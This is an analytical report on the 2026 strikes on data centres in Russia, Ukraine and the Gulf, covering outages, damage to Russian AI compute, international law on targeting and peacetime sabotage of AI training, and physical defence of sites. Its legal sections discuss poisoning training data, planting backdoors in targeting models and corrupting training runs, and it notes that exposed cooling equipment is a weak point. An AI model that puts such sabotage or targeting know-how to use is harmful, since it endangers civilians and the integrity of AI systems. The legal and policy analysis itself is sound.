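The Reuters report *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, published by KSL, describes the attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's plans to match American and Chinese AI. If that is right, they would be the first known air strikes meant to slow another country's AI development, though Russia is far from leading the field.

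The choice of targets offers some support for this. Ukraine struck three of Yandex's six data centres, including the two that housed its supercomputers. If it had picked three at random, it would have had a one in five chance of hitting both. But Ukraine had other reasons to choose these sites, since striking three large data centres would disrupt taxis and payments whether or not they contained supercomputers.

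The attack on Balakovo is better evidence because Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, was still building the site, so hitting it could do little to disrupt banking that week. The attack could delay the supercomputer due to start there in 2027, but it could also simply cost a state-controlled bank a lot of money.

Ukraine had already been attacking oil refineries and the warehouses of Russia's biggest online retailers, Wildberries and Ozon. The strikes on data centres fit into that economic campaign, and Zelensky described them as retaliation. Ukraine may also have wanted to slow Russian AI, but its leaders are not known to have given that as a reason.

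### What stopped working

After the first strike, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. As more sites failed, people had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and Yandex Pay. In some homes, Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, and the smart devices connected to it stopped working. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also reported persistent navigation failures.

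The outages also disrupted other companies' services, including those of retailers, an online psychotherapy provider and the Russian version of TikTok. Some commercial courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company did not disclose how many were affected.

Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three in four days, according to *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. If all six sites were equally busy, losing three would double the load on the rest. Yandex soon advised its cloud customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its cloud.

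Yandex also arranged for three competitors, including VK Cloud, to take customers who wanted to move. Nine days after Russian media reported these agreements, Ukraine hit VK's data centre in St Petersburg. It is unclear whether any of Yandex's former customers had data there. On 10 October, Yandex changed its terms of service so that it would not be liable for failures caused by drone strikes.

Most experts quoted by the Associated Press expected repairs to take months or even years. By 10 November, Yandex's cloud customers could again reach about 97% of the data that the strikes had cut off, but the company said the other 3% was gone for good. Most services were working again, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), which cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the repair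 estimate.

The Moscow Times also reports that the sites hit in October made up roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, but Ukraine did not destroy all of that capacity. If the figure refers to the three Yandex sites, which have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, Kaluga, which lost only some of its modules, accounts for more than half of it. Sasovo and Vladimir, which shut down completely, would account for about 5% of national capacity.

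Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced the activity of bots, automated accounts that spread propaganda on social media. Others soon disputed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Activity could have dipped briefly if some operators ran their bots on Yandex's cloud. But they could have rented servers from almost anyone, including companies outside Russia, and the number of bots that people notice also varies with the news and how many accounts the platforms remove. There is no good reason to believe the claim without counts from before and after the strikes that allow for such changes.

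### The damage to Yandex's AI computing

Yandex confirmed that the Sasovo and Vladimir data centres had shut down completely. Before its data centres were attacked, it had said that its supercomputers ran on Nvidia's A100 chips, a model from 2020. As of mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the attacks had damaged any supercomputers, and no public evidence since then has shown whether they did.

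Fire can ruin chips, and smoke and water can corrode them. But the halls containing the supercomputers may have survived and only lost power or cooling, in which case Yandex could restart the machines or move them. Either way, any training run on them would have stopped. Yandex could continue it elsewhere only if it had a checkpoint stored at another site and enough chips to run it.

Much of the more pessimistic commentary assumes that the strikes destroyed the chips. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". A week earlier, Reuters had reported his more cautious view that damage to the supercomputers could set the industry back.

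If the chips are gone, Yandex will struggle to replace them. Western sanctions block direct purchases, so Russian buyers have to pay extra and find a middleman willing to take the risk. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on 29 September, before any of the strikes on Russia, that difficulty buying modern chips was the biggest reason for Russia's lag in AI. Sberbank is negotiating with Chinese chipmakers, but one of its executives considers Nvidia's software a bigger problem than the chips, because most AI developers have built their programs around it.

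Even the total loss of Yandex's supercomputers would hardly matter to the global AI race. The three machines had about 3,800 A100 chips in total when Yandex unveiled them in 2021. Each A100 is about a third as fast as the chips Meta used for Llama 3. Together, the three machines would need more than six years for a training run of 10^26 operations, which 29,000 of Meta's chips could finish in about 100 days. Yandex has probably bought newer hardware since 2021, but the gap is very large. If 115 megawatts is 11% of Russia's capacity, all its data centres together draw about one gigawatt, roughly as much as one of the world's largest AI sites.

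The Council on Foreign Relations also expects minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind the leaders. It cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Sberbank estimates that its own models and Yandex's are up to nine months behind, but this seems optimistic, and the company has an incentive to overstate the quality of its products. On either estimate, no leading developer abroad depends on Yandex's progress.

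The effect inside Russia could be more serious. YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat share the domestic market, and President Vladimir Putin is counting on AI to make up for a shortage of workers. Russia can still train models because Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow, away from the sites that Ukraine hit. But the country's two main developers were already short of chips before October.

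The strikes may also have military consequences. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had recently announced plans to give developers data from drone attacks to train AI on (*Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes*, 2026). Losing big clusters would probably do less harm to this work than to chatbots, because a model that recognises vehicles in drone video can be small enough to run on the drone and takes far fewer chips to train.

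### Many small providers against a few large sites

Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, so although a strike can disconnect a district of Kyiv, Russia would have to hit a great many buildings to disconnect the country. Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence adviser who tracks Russian jammers, calls the network one of the most distributed in the world. Ukraine also keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, and since the September strikes officials have been moving more equipment abroad or underground.

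Russia, by contrast, requires data to stay in the country under its policy of digital sovereignty, which is meant to keep foreign governments and companies from controlling its internet. According to Fortune, this policy has made Russia extremely vulnerable. Large sites are cheaper to run than many small ones, but a successful strike on a large one does more damage. The three Yandex data centres each held, on average, nearly 4% of national capacity. Russia is also too big to protect everywhere, and Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says it doesn't have enough air defences.

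Sberbank's customers noticed nothing, which may simply be because its Balakovo site was unfinished. Some Russian commentators instead concluded that state-controlled Sberbank protects its sites better than Yandex does.

The comparison also makes Ukraine look somewhat more resilient than it was. Russia attacked many companies that mainly carried internet traffic, which can often take another route, while Yandex stored customers' data and ran their software, which are harder to move quickly. Ukraine also had no comparable AI supercomputers to lose. A country with only small, scattered data centres is hard to disconnect, but would also struggle to train a large model. Small providers also have little money for repairs, and the Institute for the Study of War expects the strikes to raise prices for Ukrainian customers.

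### Pollution

A large data centre contains diesel for backup generators, refrigerants, rooms full of batteries, and many tonnes of plastic and metal. Burning cable insulation can release hydrogen chloride, an irritant gas, and damaged lithium batteries can release hydrogen fluoride, which is more toxic. Water used to fight a fire can carry fuel and heavy metals into drains and soil.

Nobody knows how much of this pollution has reached people living near the sites. CEOBS calls the pollution risks new and poorly understood, and notes that data centres are often in populated areas. It cites a conservative estimate of 27 wartime attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, and says coverage of them has dealt with lost services rather than pollution. The risk probably varies a lot between sites, since a data centre on one floor of a Kyiv office block holds much less fuel than the Kaluga campus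 but has more neighbours.

The data centre at Balakovo is close to a hydroelectric dam and to the nuclear power plant that supplies its electricity. There were no reports of damage to either, but a drone that misses the data centre could hit one of them, which would be much more dangerous.

CEOBS expects such pollution to become more likely, partly because companies are building more and larger data centres and partly because attacks may spread beyond war zones. On 18 October somebody tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, in an attack allegedly commissioned by Russia. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was Starlink equipment kept there.

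### November and December

Russia had resumed its attacks on data centres by 19 October, the day after the strike on VK. A ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a Datagroup data centre, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). In September, Datagroup kept running from backup sites, but each lost site leaves it with fewer places to move its work.

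In November Russian companies were looking for space in foreign data centres, particularly in Kazakhstan. Some had begun moving their services, while others only wanted backups. The Kyiv Independent, citing Kommersant, reports that customers were already using nearly 90% of the cloud capacity available in Russia. That leaves too little spare capacity to absorb a large loss. For example, if 90 of every 100 servers are busy and 11 fail, the remaining 89 can't handle all the work, even at full capacity.

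In early November, Putin issued a decree ordering data centres to reserve capacity for government systems (Hyatt, 2026, *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*). A new commission can claim this capacity, and the operator then has 24 hours to make it available. This should help tax offices and courts keep running after the next strike, but banks and shops can't use any servers kept free for the government, which gives businesses another reason to look for capacity abroad.

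Neither government is known to have proposed sparing data centres. News reports from 10 and 11 November describe Ukraine's October strikes but mention no newer ones. Ukraine may have held back or shifted to other targets, or the reporting may be incomplete. Russia continued its strikes. On 3 December its defence ministry said that drones had hit a data centre north of Kyiv that worked for the Ukrainian military, as well as two electrical substations that supplied arms factories, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

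## When a data centre is a lawful target

Iran and Russia both said the data centres they bombed served enemy armed forces. If that was true of a particular building, the strike on it may have been lawful, even if the building also served banks and hospitals. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs these strikes and binds both sides equally, whichever started the war.

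The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, but states and lawyers generally accept that its definition of a military objective binds everyone as customary law.

### The test

Article 52(2) of the protocol sets two conditions, and an object has to meet both before anyone may attack it:

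1. Through its nature, location, purpose or use, the object makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at that moment.

Anything else is a civilian object. An ordinary data centre isn't military by nature, so arguments are usually about its use (what it does now) or its purpose (what the enemy intends to do with it). Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, consider the first condition fairly easy to meet and the second, a definite military advantage, more important. The advantage is definite if the attacker can identify it and isn't merely hoping for it. It must also be military, so frightening investors doesn't count.

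Schmitt writes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an attacker has to assess each object separately and can't declare a whole company or network a target. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon therefore doesn't make every Amazon building a target. Schmitt adds that an object becomes civilian again when its military use ends, unless there is good reason to expect that use to resume. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt about a building has to presume it is civilian.

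### Four data centres

A data centre that runs an army's targeting software normally meets both conditions, because losing it would interrupt the army's strikes. But if the software can switch to another city within seconds, destroying one site gains the attacker very little. Klonowska and Schmitt would still call this a definite advantage, and would consider its small size when weighing it against civilian harm. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy, however, suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) that destroying a server might not bring enough of an advantage if the enemy keeps the same information in several places.

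Cloud work can also move overnight. An attacker relying on last week's intelligence could bomb a building that the army has since left.

A data centre that stores tax, court or hospital records is a civilian object, even if the government owns it. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of personnel files on park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Storing those files would not make a data centre a lawful target, even though the rangers' employer has "Army" in its name.

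Training a model for future military use is the hardest case. A data centre where a contractor trains a model to recognise tanks in drone video for the army resembles a factory building tanks that haven't reached the front yet. Klonowska and Schmitt include training and updating military AI among the uses that can make a data centre a target. Training a general chatbot is different, because both the army and civilian customers such as schools might later license it. Schmitt would require evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen, and the mere possibility of converting a civilian object to military use doesn't meet that standard.

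Alcala and Nasu interpret "purpose" more broadly. They think a data centre could qualify as a lawful target before any army has used it, and that a contract for military use of its equipment could be enough evidence. They also suggest that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify because an army could run battlefield simulations on them. They warn against presuming that such sites are targets, and accept that a powerful computer might not qualify if the enemy had several alternatives. The argument from computing power still seems too broad, because it would make the largest site of every leading AI company a possible target in a war, even though most of those sites are used for ordinary commercial work.

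According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a data centre is not a lawful target just because it has trained a model for the enemy. The enemy's army has its own copy of the weights, so bombing the site would not affect the model at the front. It would be different if the data centre retrained the model every week on new drone footage, which an army might well need once its opponent changed its camouflage.

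### When soldiers and civilians share a building

The law has no separate category for "dual-use" objects, which serve both military and civilian purposes. On the majority view, a whole building becomes a military objective even if only 5% of its servers run targeting software. Schmitt holds a minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. On a campus with several buildings, only the ones in military use are lawful targets.

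Attacking a military objective can still be illegal. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker also has to take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Governments disagree about whether the civilian parts of a shared building count in this assessment. The United States and Israel think they don't, at least when an attacker can't hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret these rules, thinks they do.

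Suppose a data centre contains 1,000 servers, 50 of which run an army's targeting software. The other 950 belong to banks, shops and a hospital. The building is empty at night, but a block of flats stands across the road. An attacker plans to destroy the building with a missile at 3 a.m.

On the American and Israeli view, the attacker has to weigh the danger to the people in the flats, the damage to the flats, and any deaths or injuries it can foresee from the hospital losing its records, but it can ignore the destruction of the 950 servers. On the ICRC's view, it has to count the servers it could identify as purely civilian. It also has to consider whether it could spare them, for example by disabling the 50 military servers with a cyberattack.

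If the army has no other copy of the software and is about to launch an offensive, the strike could be lawful on both views. If a copy in another city would take over within a minute, destroying 950 civilian servers for so small a military advantage would probably be unlawful under the ICRC's approach. On the American and Israeli view, the strike might still be lawful if the missile was accurate enough to spare the flats and if the hospital had a backup. Neither approach includes a formula for comparing servers with military advantage, so two conscientious commanders could reach different answers.

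Much of what civilians lose in such a strike may not count on either view. Klonowska and Schmitt note that losing access to a bank account doesn't matter legally unless it leads to physical consequences such as severe hunger. Lawyers disagree about whether the loss of a service without physical harm can ever count. The attacker is also responsible only for effects it could foresee, and cloud providers rarely reveal which services run in which building.

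### When a cyber operation is an attack

The full set of rules on proportionality and precautions applies only to an "attack", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A missile strike is clearly an attack, but a program that erases a server's data without damaging the hardware may not be.

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a UNIDIR report from July, examined what governments have said about this. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published national positions on international law in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic divide the relevant ones into restrictive and expansive interpretations:

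| Question | States that address it | Restrictive | Expansive | Undecided or no detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is an attack? | 24 | 6: it has to cause physical harm or something equivalent | 12: disabling a system can be enough | 6 |
| Is data an object? | 11 | 2: no | 7: yes | 2 |

Most governments have said nothing on either question, so the broad readings favoured by most of those that have spoken don't settle the law. The stated positions also differ. Israel counts a loss of function only if it is part of a chain of events leading to physical damage, as when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. France counts any operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily.

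The second question matters because the law protects civilian "objects". Israel and Denmark consider data too intangible to count as an object, though they accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The ICRC argues that leaving essential civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected would defeat the purpose of the law.

How the law applies to the 2024 wiping of the Russian cloud provider OwenCloud depends on which view is correct. On the restrictive view, it was probably not an attack, because the hackers are not known to have damaged any hardware. On the expansive view, they were allowed to delete only data that contributed to Russian military action. If they wiped every customer's files without distinguishing between them, the operation was probably indiscriminate and therefore illegal.

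Even on the restrictive view, armed forces have to take constant care to spare civilians. It is less clear whether they may direct an operation at a civilian system if the operation doesn't count as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic seem to give both answers in different parts of their report.

Under the expansive view, an attacker may also have to use a cyber operation to delete the enemy's files instead of bombing its data centre, if this would bring a similar military advantage with less danger to civilians.

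### Deleting or corrupting training data

On the expansive view, the data used to train an army's drone-recognition model can itself be a military objective, so an enemy may delete it if doing so offers a definite military advantage. That is doubtful if the army keeps copies elsewhere. A civilian company's training data is protected under this view. On the restrictive view, deleting either dataset is not an attack unless it would foreseeably cause physical harm.

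Corruption is harder to classify than deletion, because the data is still there and the computers still work. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* mentions particular disagreement over whether operations that only manipulate data are attacks. A model with a hidden backdoor provides its normal service until somebody uses the trigger, so the French definition might not cover the poisoning itself. Germany's position refers to harming information stored on a system, so it would cover the poisoning more easily.

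If a saboteur can foresee that corrupting the model will kill or injure people, the operation counts as an attack under every interpretation of the term. Making a targeting model overlook tanks might endanger only the soldiers who rely on it, but making it mistake ambulances for tanks would foreseeably kill civilians. That would be illegal even though the model belonged to the enemy's army.

A saboteur who plants poisoned text on public websites can't control who trains models on it. The text could end up in civilian models, including those of companies in neutral countries. If the operation counts as an attack, it could be indiscriminate for the same reason as malware that spreads uncontrollably.

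### Were the Gulf strikes legal?

Iran said it hit Amazon's site in Bahrain on 1 March to find out what the site did for the American military. That is not a legal justification, because an attacker has to establish that a building is a military objective before striking it. Klonowska and Schmitt think Iran more likely attacked the sites because the enemy might have been using them. If so, the legality of the strikes depends on how much doubt Iran had about that use.

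They conclude that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to have one later. But they don't decide whether that was the case, because no public information shows who was using the sites. Even if the sites were military objectives, too little is known to judge whether the strikes were proportionate.

Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, go further and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They have too little information to judge the strikes on data centres in Tehran, but think those also risk being indiscriminate. They argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers in a shared building, so bombing the building may be indiscriminate even if the military does use it. This argument is hard to reconcile with the majority view that the whole building is the military objective.

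Their conclusion about Iran doesn't depend on that argument. If Iran didn't know what the sites were doing, which RUSI thinks highly likely, the presumption of civilian status applies and the strikes look illegal. To get a criminal conviction, a prosecutor would also have to prove what the people who ordered the strikes knew and intended.

Iran called its July attack in Bahrain a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. This resembles a claim of reprisal, an otherwise illegal act intended to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran is not a party to it. Customary law may still allow them under strict conditions, which Schmitt sets out. The victim must demand that the violations stop, try other means and give a warning. The reprisal must be proportionate, authorised by very senior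 leaders and directed at the state responsible. Because of the last condition, Schmitt rejects the idea that Iran could punish the United States by attacking Kuwait. The same reasoning applies to a data centre in Bahrain, even if an American company owns it.

### The Russian and Ukrainian justifications

In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine Russia's and Ukraine's reasons for attacking each other's data centres. ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, reports that they think Ukraine's strikes may breach the law because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had military uses. The outlet's headline presents this possible breach as definite and doesn't mention Russia's strikes.

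Russia said that particular companies carried Ukrainian military traffic, which is the kind of reason the law requires. If that was true, their data centres could be military objectives, though the proportionality rule would still protect the people in any office building that housed one. But Russia has published no more evidence than Ukraine has. In Sputnik's *Russia’s Methodical Data Center Strikes Wiping Out Ukraine’s Dual-Use Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the Russian military analyst Alexei Leonkov adds another aim, hindering Ukrainian scamming operations inside Russia, but that would not count as a military advantage.

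Zelensky described Ukraine's strikes as a response in kind. This fails as a legal argument because Ukraine and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, which bans reprisals against civilian objects, and Russia's own violations don't lift the ban.

Another possible justification is that the strikes weaken the economy that pays for Russia's war. In June, before Ukraine hit any of these sites, Zelensky announced a 40-day campaign "to press for an end to the war", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way*. Schmitt doesn't accept such pressure as a military advantage. He acknowledges that an international commission made this less clear in a case between Eritrea and Ethiopia, when it reasoned that few military advantages were more evident than effective pressure to end a war.

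The United States takes a broader view than most countries and allows attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort. Casey Biggerstaff, another law professor at West Point, defends a careful version of this view in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He argues that an attacker can sometimes trace money from a particular facility to military operations, but that a facility's general importance to the economy isn't enough to make it a lawful target. He cites a claim by the head of Ukraine's security service that oil extraction and refining provide about 90% of Russia's defence budget. Even so, he thinks the legality of strikes on facilities that mainly export oil is too close to decide.

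The case for treating Yandex as a lawful target is much weaker than the case for oil. The state taxes some of the profits from Yandex's taxi and advertising businesses and spends some of that tax on the army. Almost any successful Russian company would be a lawful target by that reasoning. A reported Ukrainian attack on the finance ministry's tax databases was aimed more directly at the state's revenue, but Ukraine would still have to show that losing the databases affected military operations.

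Ukraine would have a stronger legal case if it could show that a particular site was training models for drones or storing military data. The strike on Sasovo may also differ from the others because the data centre is inside a machine-tool plant. If the plant was supplying the Russian army, Ukraine could have been entitled to attack it whatever Yandex's computers were doing. As far as is publicly known, that argument does not apply to Kaluga or Vladimir.

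### What defenders owe their own civilians

A state that expects to be attacked must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control. For data centres, this mostly means keeping military computing away from civilian computing. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face once a war begins.

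Their earlier article describes three options. An army can avoid shared data centres altogether. It can rent from a commercial provider but use physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If separation isn't feasible, it can at least avoid sites that also hold health or banking data.

South Korea chose the first option. Its Defense Integrated Data Center brings together more than a thousand systems from the armed services and the defence ministry, according to War on the Rocks, a defence website. Klonowska and Schmitt report that civilian services were unaffected when North Korea hacked the centre.

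Separating military from civilian computing has drawbacks for the army. A purely military data centre is easier to identify and lawful to bomb, and the army loses the advantages that drew it to commercial clouds. The law requires only what is feasible and lets a state consider military needs, so it doesn't clearly forbid armies from sharing data centres with civilians. Moffet and Travers argue for a firmer rule that would require states to separate the two physically. They compare putting military software in a civilian cloud to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. Even if the defender ignores its duties, the attacker must still follow the proportionality rule.

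### Should data centres be off limits?

Moffet and Travers also conclude that attacking data centres is generally prohibited. They accept that military use can make one a lawful target, but think the harm to hospitals, water supplies and other services will usually make an attack illegal. In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed broader protection through a "Digital Geneva Convention", in which governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on technology companies or critical infrastructure.

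Additional Protocol I already gives some objects extra protection. It severely restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power plants, even when they are military objectives, because such attacks could release floodwater or radioactive material. It also protects objects civilians need to survive, such as drinking water installations. Moffet and Travers suggest that this protection could extend to a data centre whose software runs a water system. This is plausible for a site that a desalination plant can't operate without, but much less so for one that mostly serves shops.

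A complete ban on attacking data centres would give every army a reason to move its targeting software into them. The law deals with a similar problem in hospitals by withdrawing protection, usually after a warning, if someone uses the hospital for acts harmful to the enemy. Applying the same rule to data centres would revive the argument about who was using the building. The warning would still give customers time to copy their data, but it would also give the army time to move its software, so attackers would probably resist the idea.

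### Sabotage in peacetime

The law of armed conflict doesn't apply when a government secretly sabotages a rival's AI training in peacetime, so the most important rules are those in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. On that view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to respond with force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

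Many governments judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional one. Stuxnet is the best precedent. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack.

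No court has ruled on the sabotage of a training run, but existing rules suggest roughly the following:

| Method | Likely status in peacetime |
|---|---|
| Copying the model weights | Espionage, which is not a use of force |
| Planting poisoned text on public websites | Probably not a use of force; unclear whether it breaks any other rule |
| Corrupting a run or deleting its checkpoints | Probably a violation of sovereignty; a use of force only on a broad view |
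| Ruining chips by disabling their cooling | Probably a use of force; an armed attack if the damage is severe enough |
| Bombing the data centre | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack |

The third row is the most contested. France has said that an operation without physical effects can be a use of force, and the Netherlands doesn't rule this out if the economic damage is very serious. On those views, destroying months of work on a model worth billions might be a use of force. Britain doesn't accept that violating another state's sovereignty in cyberspace is by itself a breach of international law. It would ask whether the sabotage was coercive enough to be a prohibited intervention in the other state's affairs.

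When illegal sabotage is not an armed attack, the victim state can respond with countermeasures. These are otherwise illegal acts that don't involve force and are meant to make the other state stop. The victim could, for example, disrupt the saboteur's training runs, but it would first need to know who was responsible.

The ban on threats constrains MAIM, which relies on threatening sabotage. A threat to use force is illegal if carrying it out would be. A government would therefore not clearly violate Article 2(4) by announcing that it might secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, but publicly threatening to bomb the rival's data centre would violate it unless the government had a valid claim of self-defence.

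### Could a feared AI justify self-defence?

Many states and lawyers accept that a country may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. The traditional standard for when it may do so comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An unfinished model that might be dangerous in a year falls far short of that standard.

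Some lawyers prefer a looser standard, under which a state may act at its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. This seems to fit the fear of superintelligence behind MAIM, but the usual version also requires the enemy to be clearly committed to an armed attack. Training a powerful model doesn't show such a commitment, any more than building an aircraft carrier does. A government would need evidence that its rival had decided to use the model in an attack, such as one on the government's nuclear forces.

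International reactions to earlier preventive strikes offer little support to a state that wants to attack sooner. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. More than 100 international law experts based in the United States reached a similar judgement about the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, in Just Security's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). But neither attack led to serious legal penalties for the attackers, so a frightened government might not give these precedents much weight.

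Self-defence is even harder to invoke over the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, because an accident is not an armed attack by that state. A state can separately plead necessity under international law if breaking a rule is its only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The International Court of Justice has accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but few claims about future AI could meet that standard while experts disagree so much. Necessity also can't excuse aggression, so at most it might cover a limited cyber operation that corrupted a training run without causing physical damage.

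A state that bombed a training site would also start an armed conflict, so the test in Article 52(2) would apply to that first strike. If a private company was training a general-purpose model there, and there was no reliable evidence of military use, the site would be a civilian object. Bombing it would violate the law of armed conflict as well as the UN Charter.

The Security Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI project if it judged the project a threat to international peace. The United States and China could each veto such a resolution, and presumably would if the project were their own.

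## Protecting data centres from physical attack

Legal protection did not stop Iran, Russia or Ukraine from hitting data centres, so owners and governments are also trying to protect them physically. Copying data to another country is a cheap and effective way to protect it. A large training site is much harder to protect because it can cost tens of billions of dollars, can't be moved, and has most of its cooling equipment outdoors.

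### Why a large site is hard to defend

The Council on Foreign Relations says data centres are vulnerable because they are large, they stay in one place and their systems depend on one another. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometres, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. An air force can move its bombers when it expects an attack, but the owner of a data centre can't move it, and an enemy has years to study the layout.

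A data centre's cooling equipment is easier to hit than its servers because it has to stand in the open air. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Fans can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it out of the building to chillers or cooling towers. An attacker can use satellite images of this equipment to choose where to aim.

Such a rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes. If the coolant stopped and the chips kept running, the rack would warm by roughly 10°C a minute, and the chips much faster. Operators would have to shut down almost at once. A drone that wrecks enough chillers, or the transformers that power them, can therefore stop a site without damaging a server. The owner would keep the chips and could restart them after repairing the cooling.

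### Why training is hard to spread out

A cloud company can run a bank's software in one city and a hospital's in another because the two systems exchange little data. A training run is harder to split between cities because its chips constantly exchange results.

If two sites jointly train a model with a trillion weights, each must send the other its proposed change to every weight after each step. At two bytes per weight, that is two terabytes. Sending this over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes, whereas a whole step takes about 20 seconds in Meta's largest runs. To finish the exchange in two seconds, the sites would need the equivalent of 800 such connections.

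Distance also causes delays that extra cables can't remove. Chips that hold different parts of the model exchange results many times within each training step, and a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If 1,000 exchanges happened one after another over that distance, they would add five seconds to every step. Developers therefore keep the chips that exchange results most often close together, and only send less frequent exchanges between sites. Google did train Gemini 2.5 across several data centres, but it owned them all. Epoch AI points out that connecting sites also adds more points of failure.

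Companies have mostly responded by building larger data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of the world's AI compute.

### Concrete and burial

The UAE is considering several kinds of protection for its AI campus. The Straits Times reports that likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, and that officials may store the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Data centres already operate in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe.

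Concrete is most useful against small warheads. A thick enough roof can keep out a Shahed drone, which carries 40 to 50 kilograms of explosive, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*. Concrete offers less protection against Russia's Kh-22 missile, which carries about a tonne.

Burial gives the hardware and data better protection, but a gigawatt of heat still has to reach the surface. The chillers and transformers stay exposed, so an underground site can still lose service. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If going underground doubled the other $14 billion, the total would rise by about a third. The delay could be a bigger drawback, because companies now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, and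 a developer that waited much longer for a tunnel would fall behind its rivals.

### Missiles and interceptor drones

The Gulf states shot down most of what Iran fired at them, but ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the missile math* reports that this cost the UAE about $1 billion a day. A Patriot missile costs around $4 million, while the Shahed drone it destroys costs $20,000 to $50,000. BISI's *The Shahed model* explains that Shaheds also fly low and slowly, under the coverage of radars meant for ballistic missiles.

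Missiles are scarce as well as expensive. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that President Zelensky said the defenders used more than 800 Patriots in three days. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* estimated the American stock at about 2,000, with 172 more due to be delivered to the Army that fiscal year. At that rate, replacing 800 would take more than four years.

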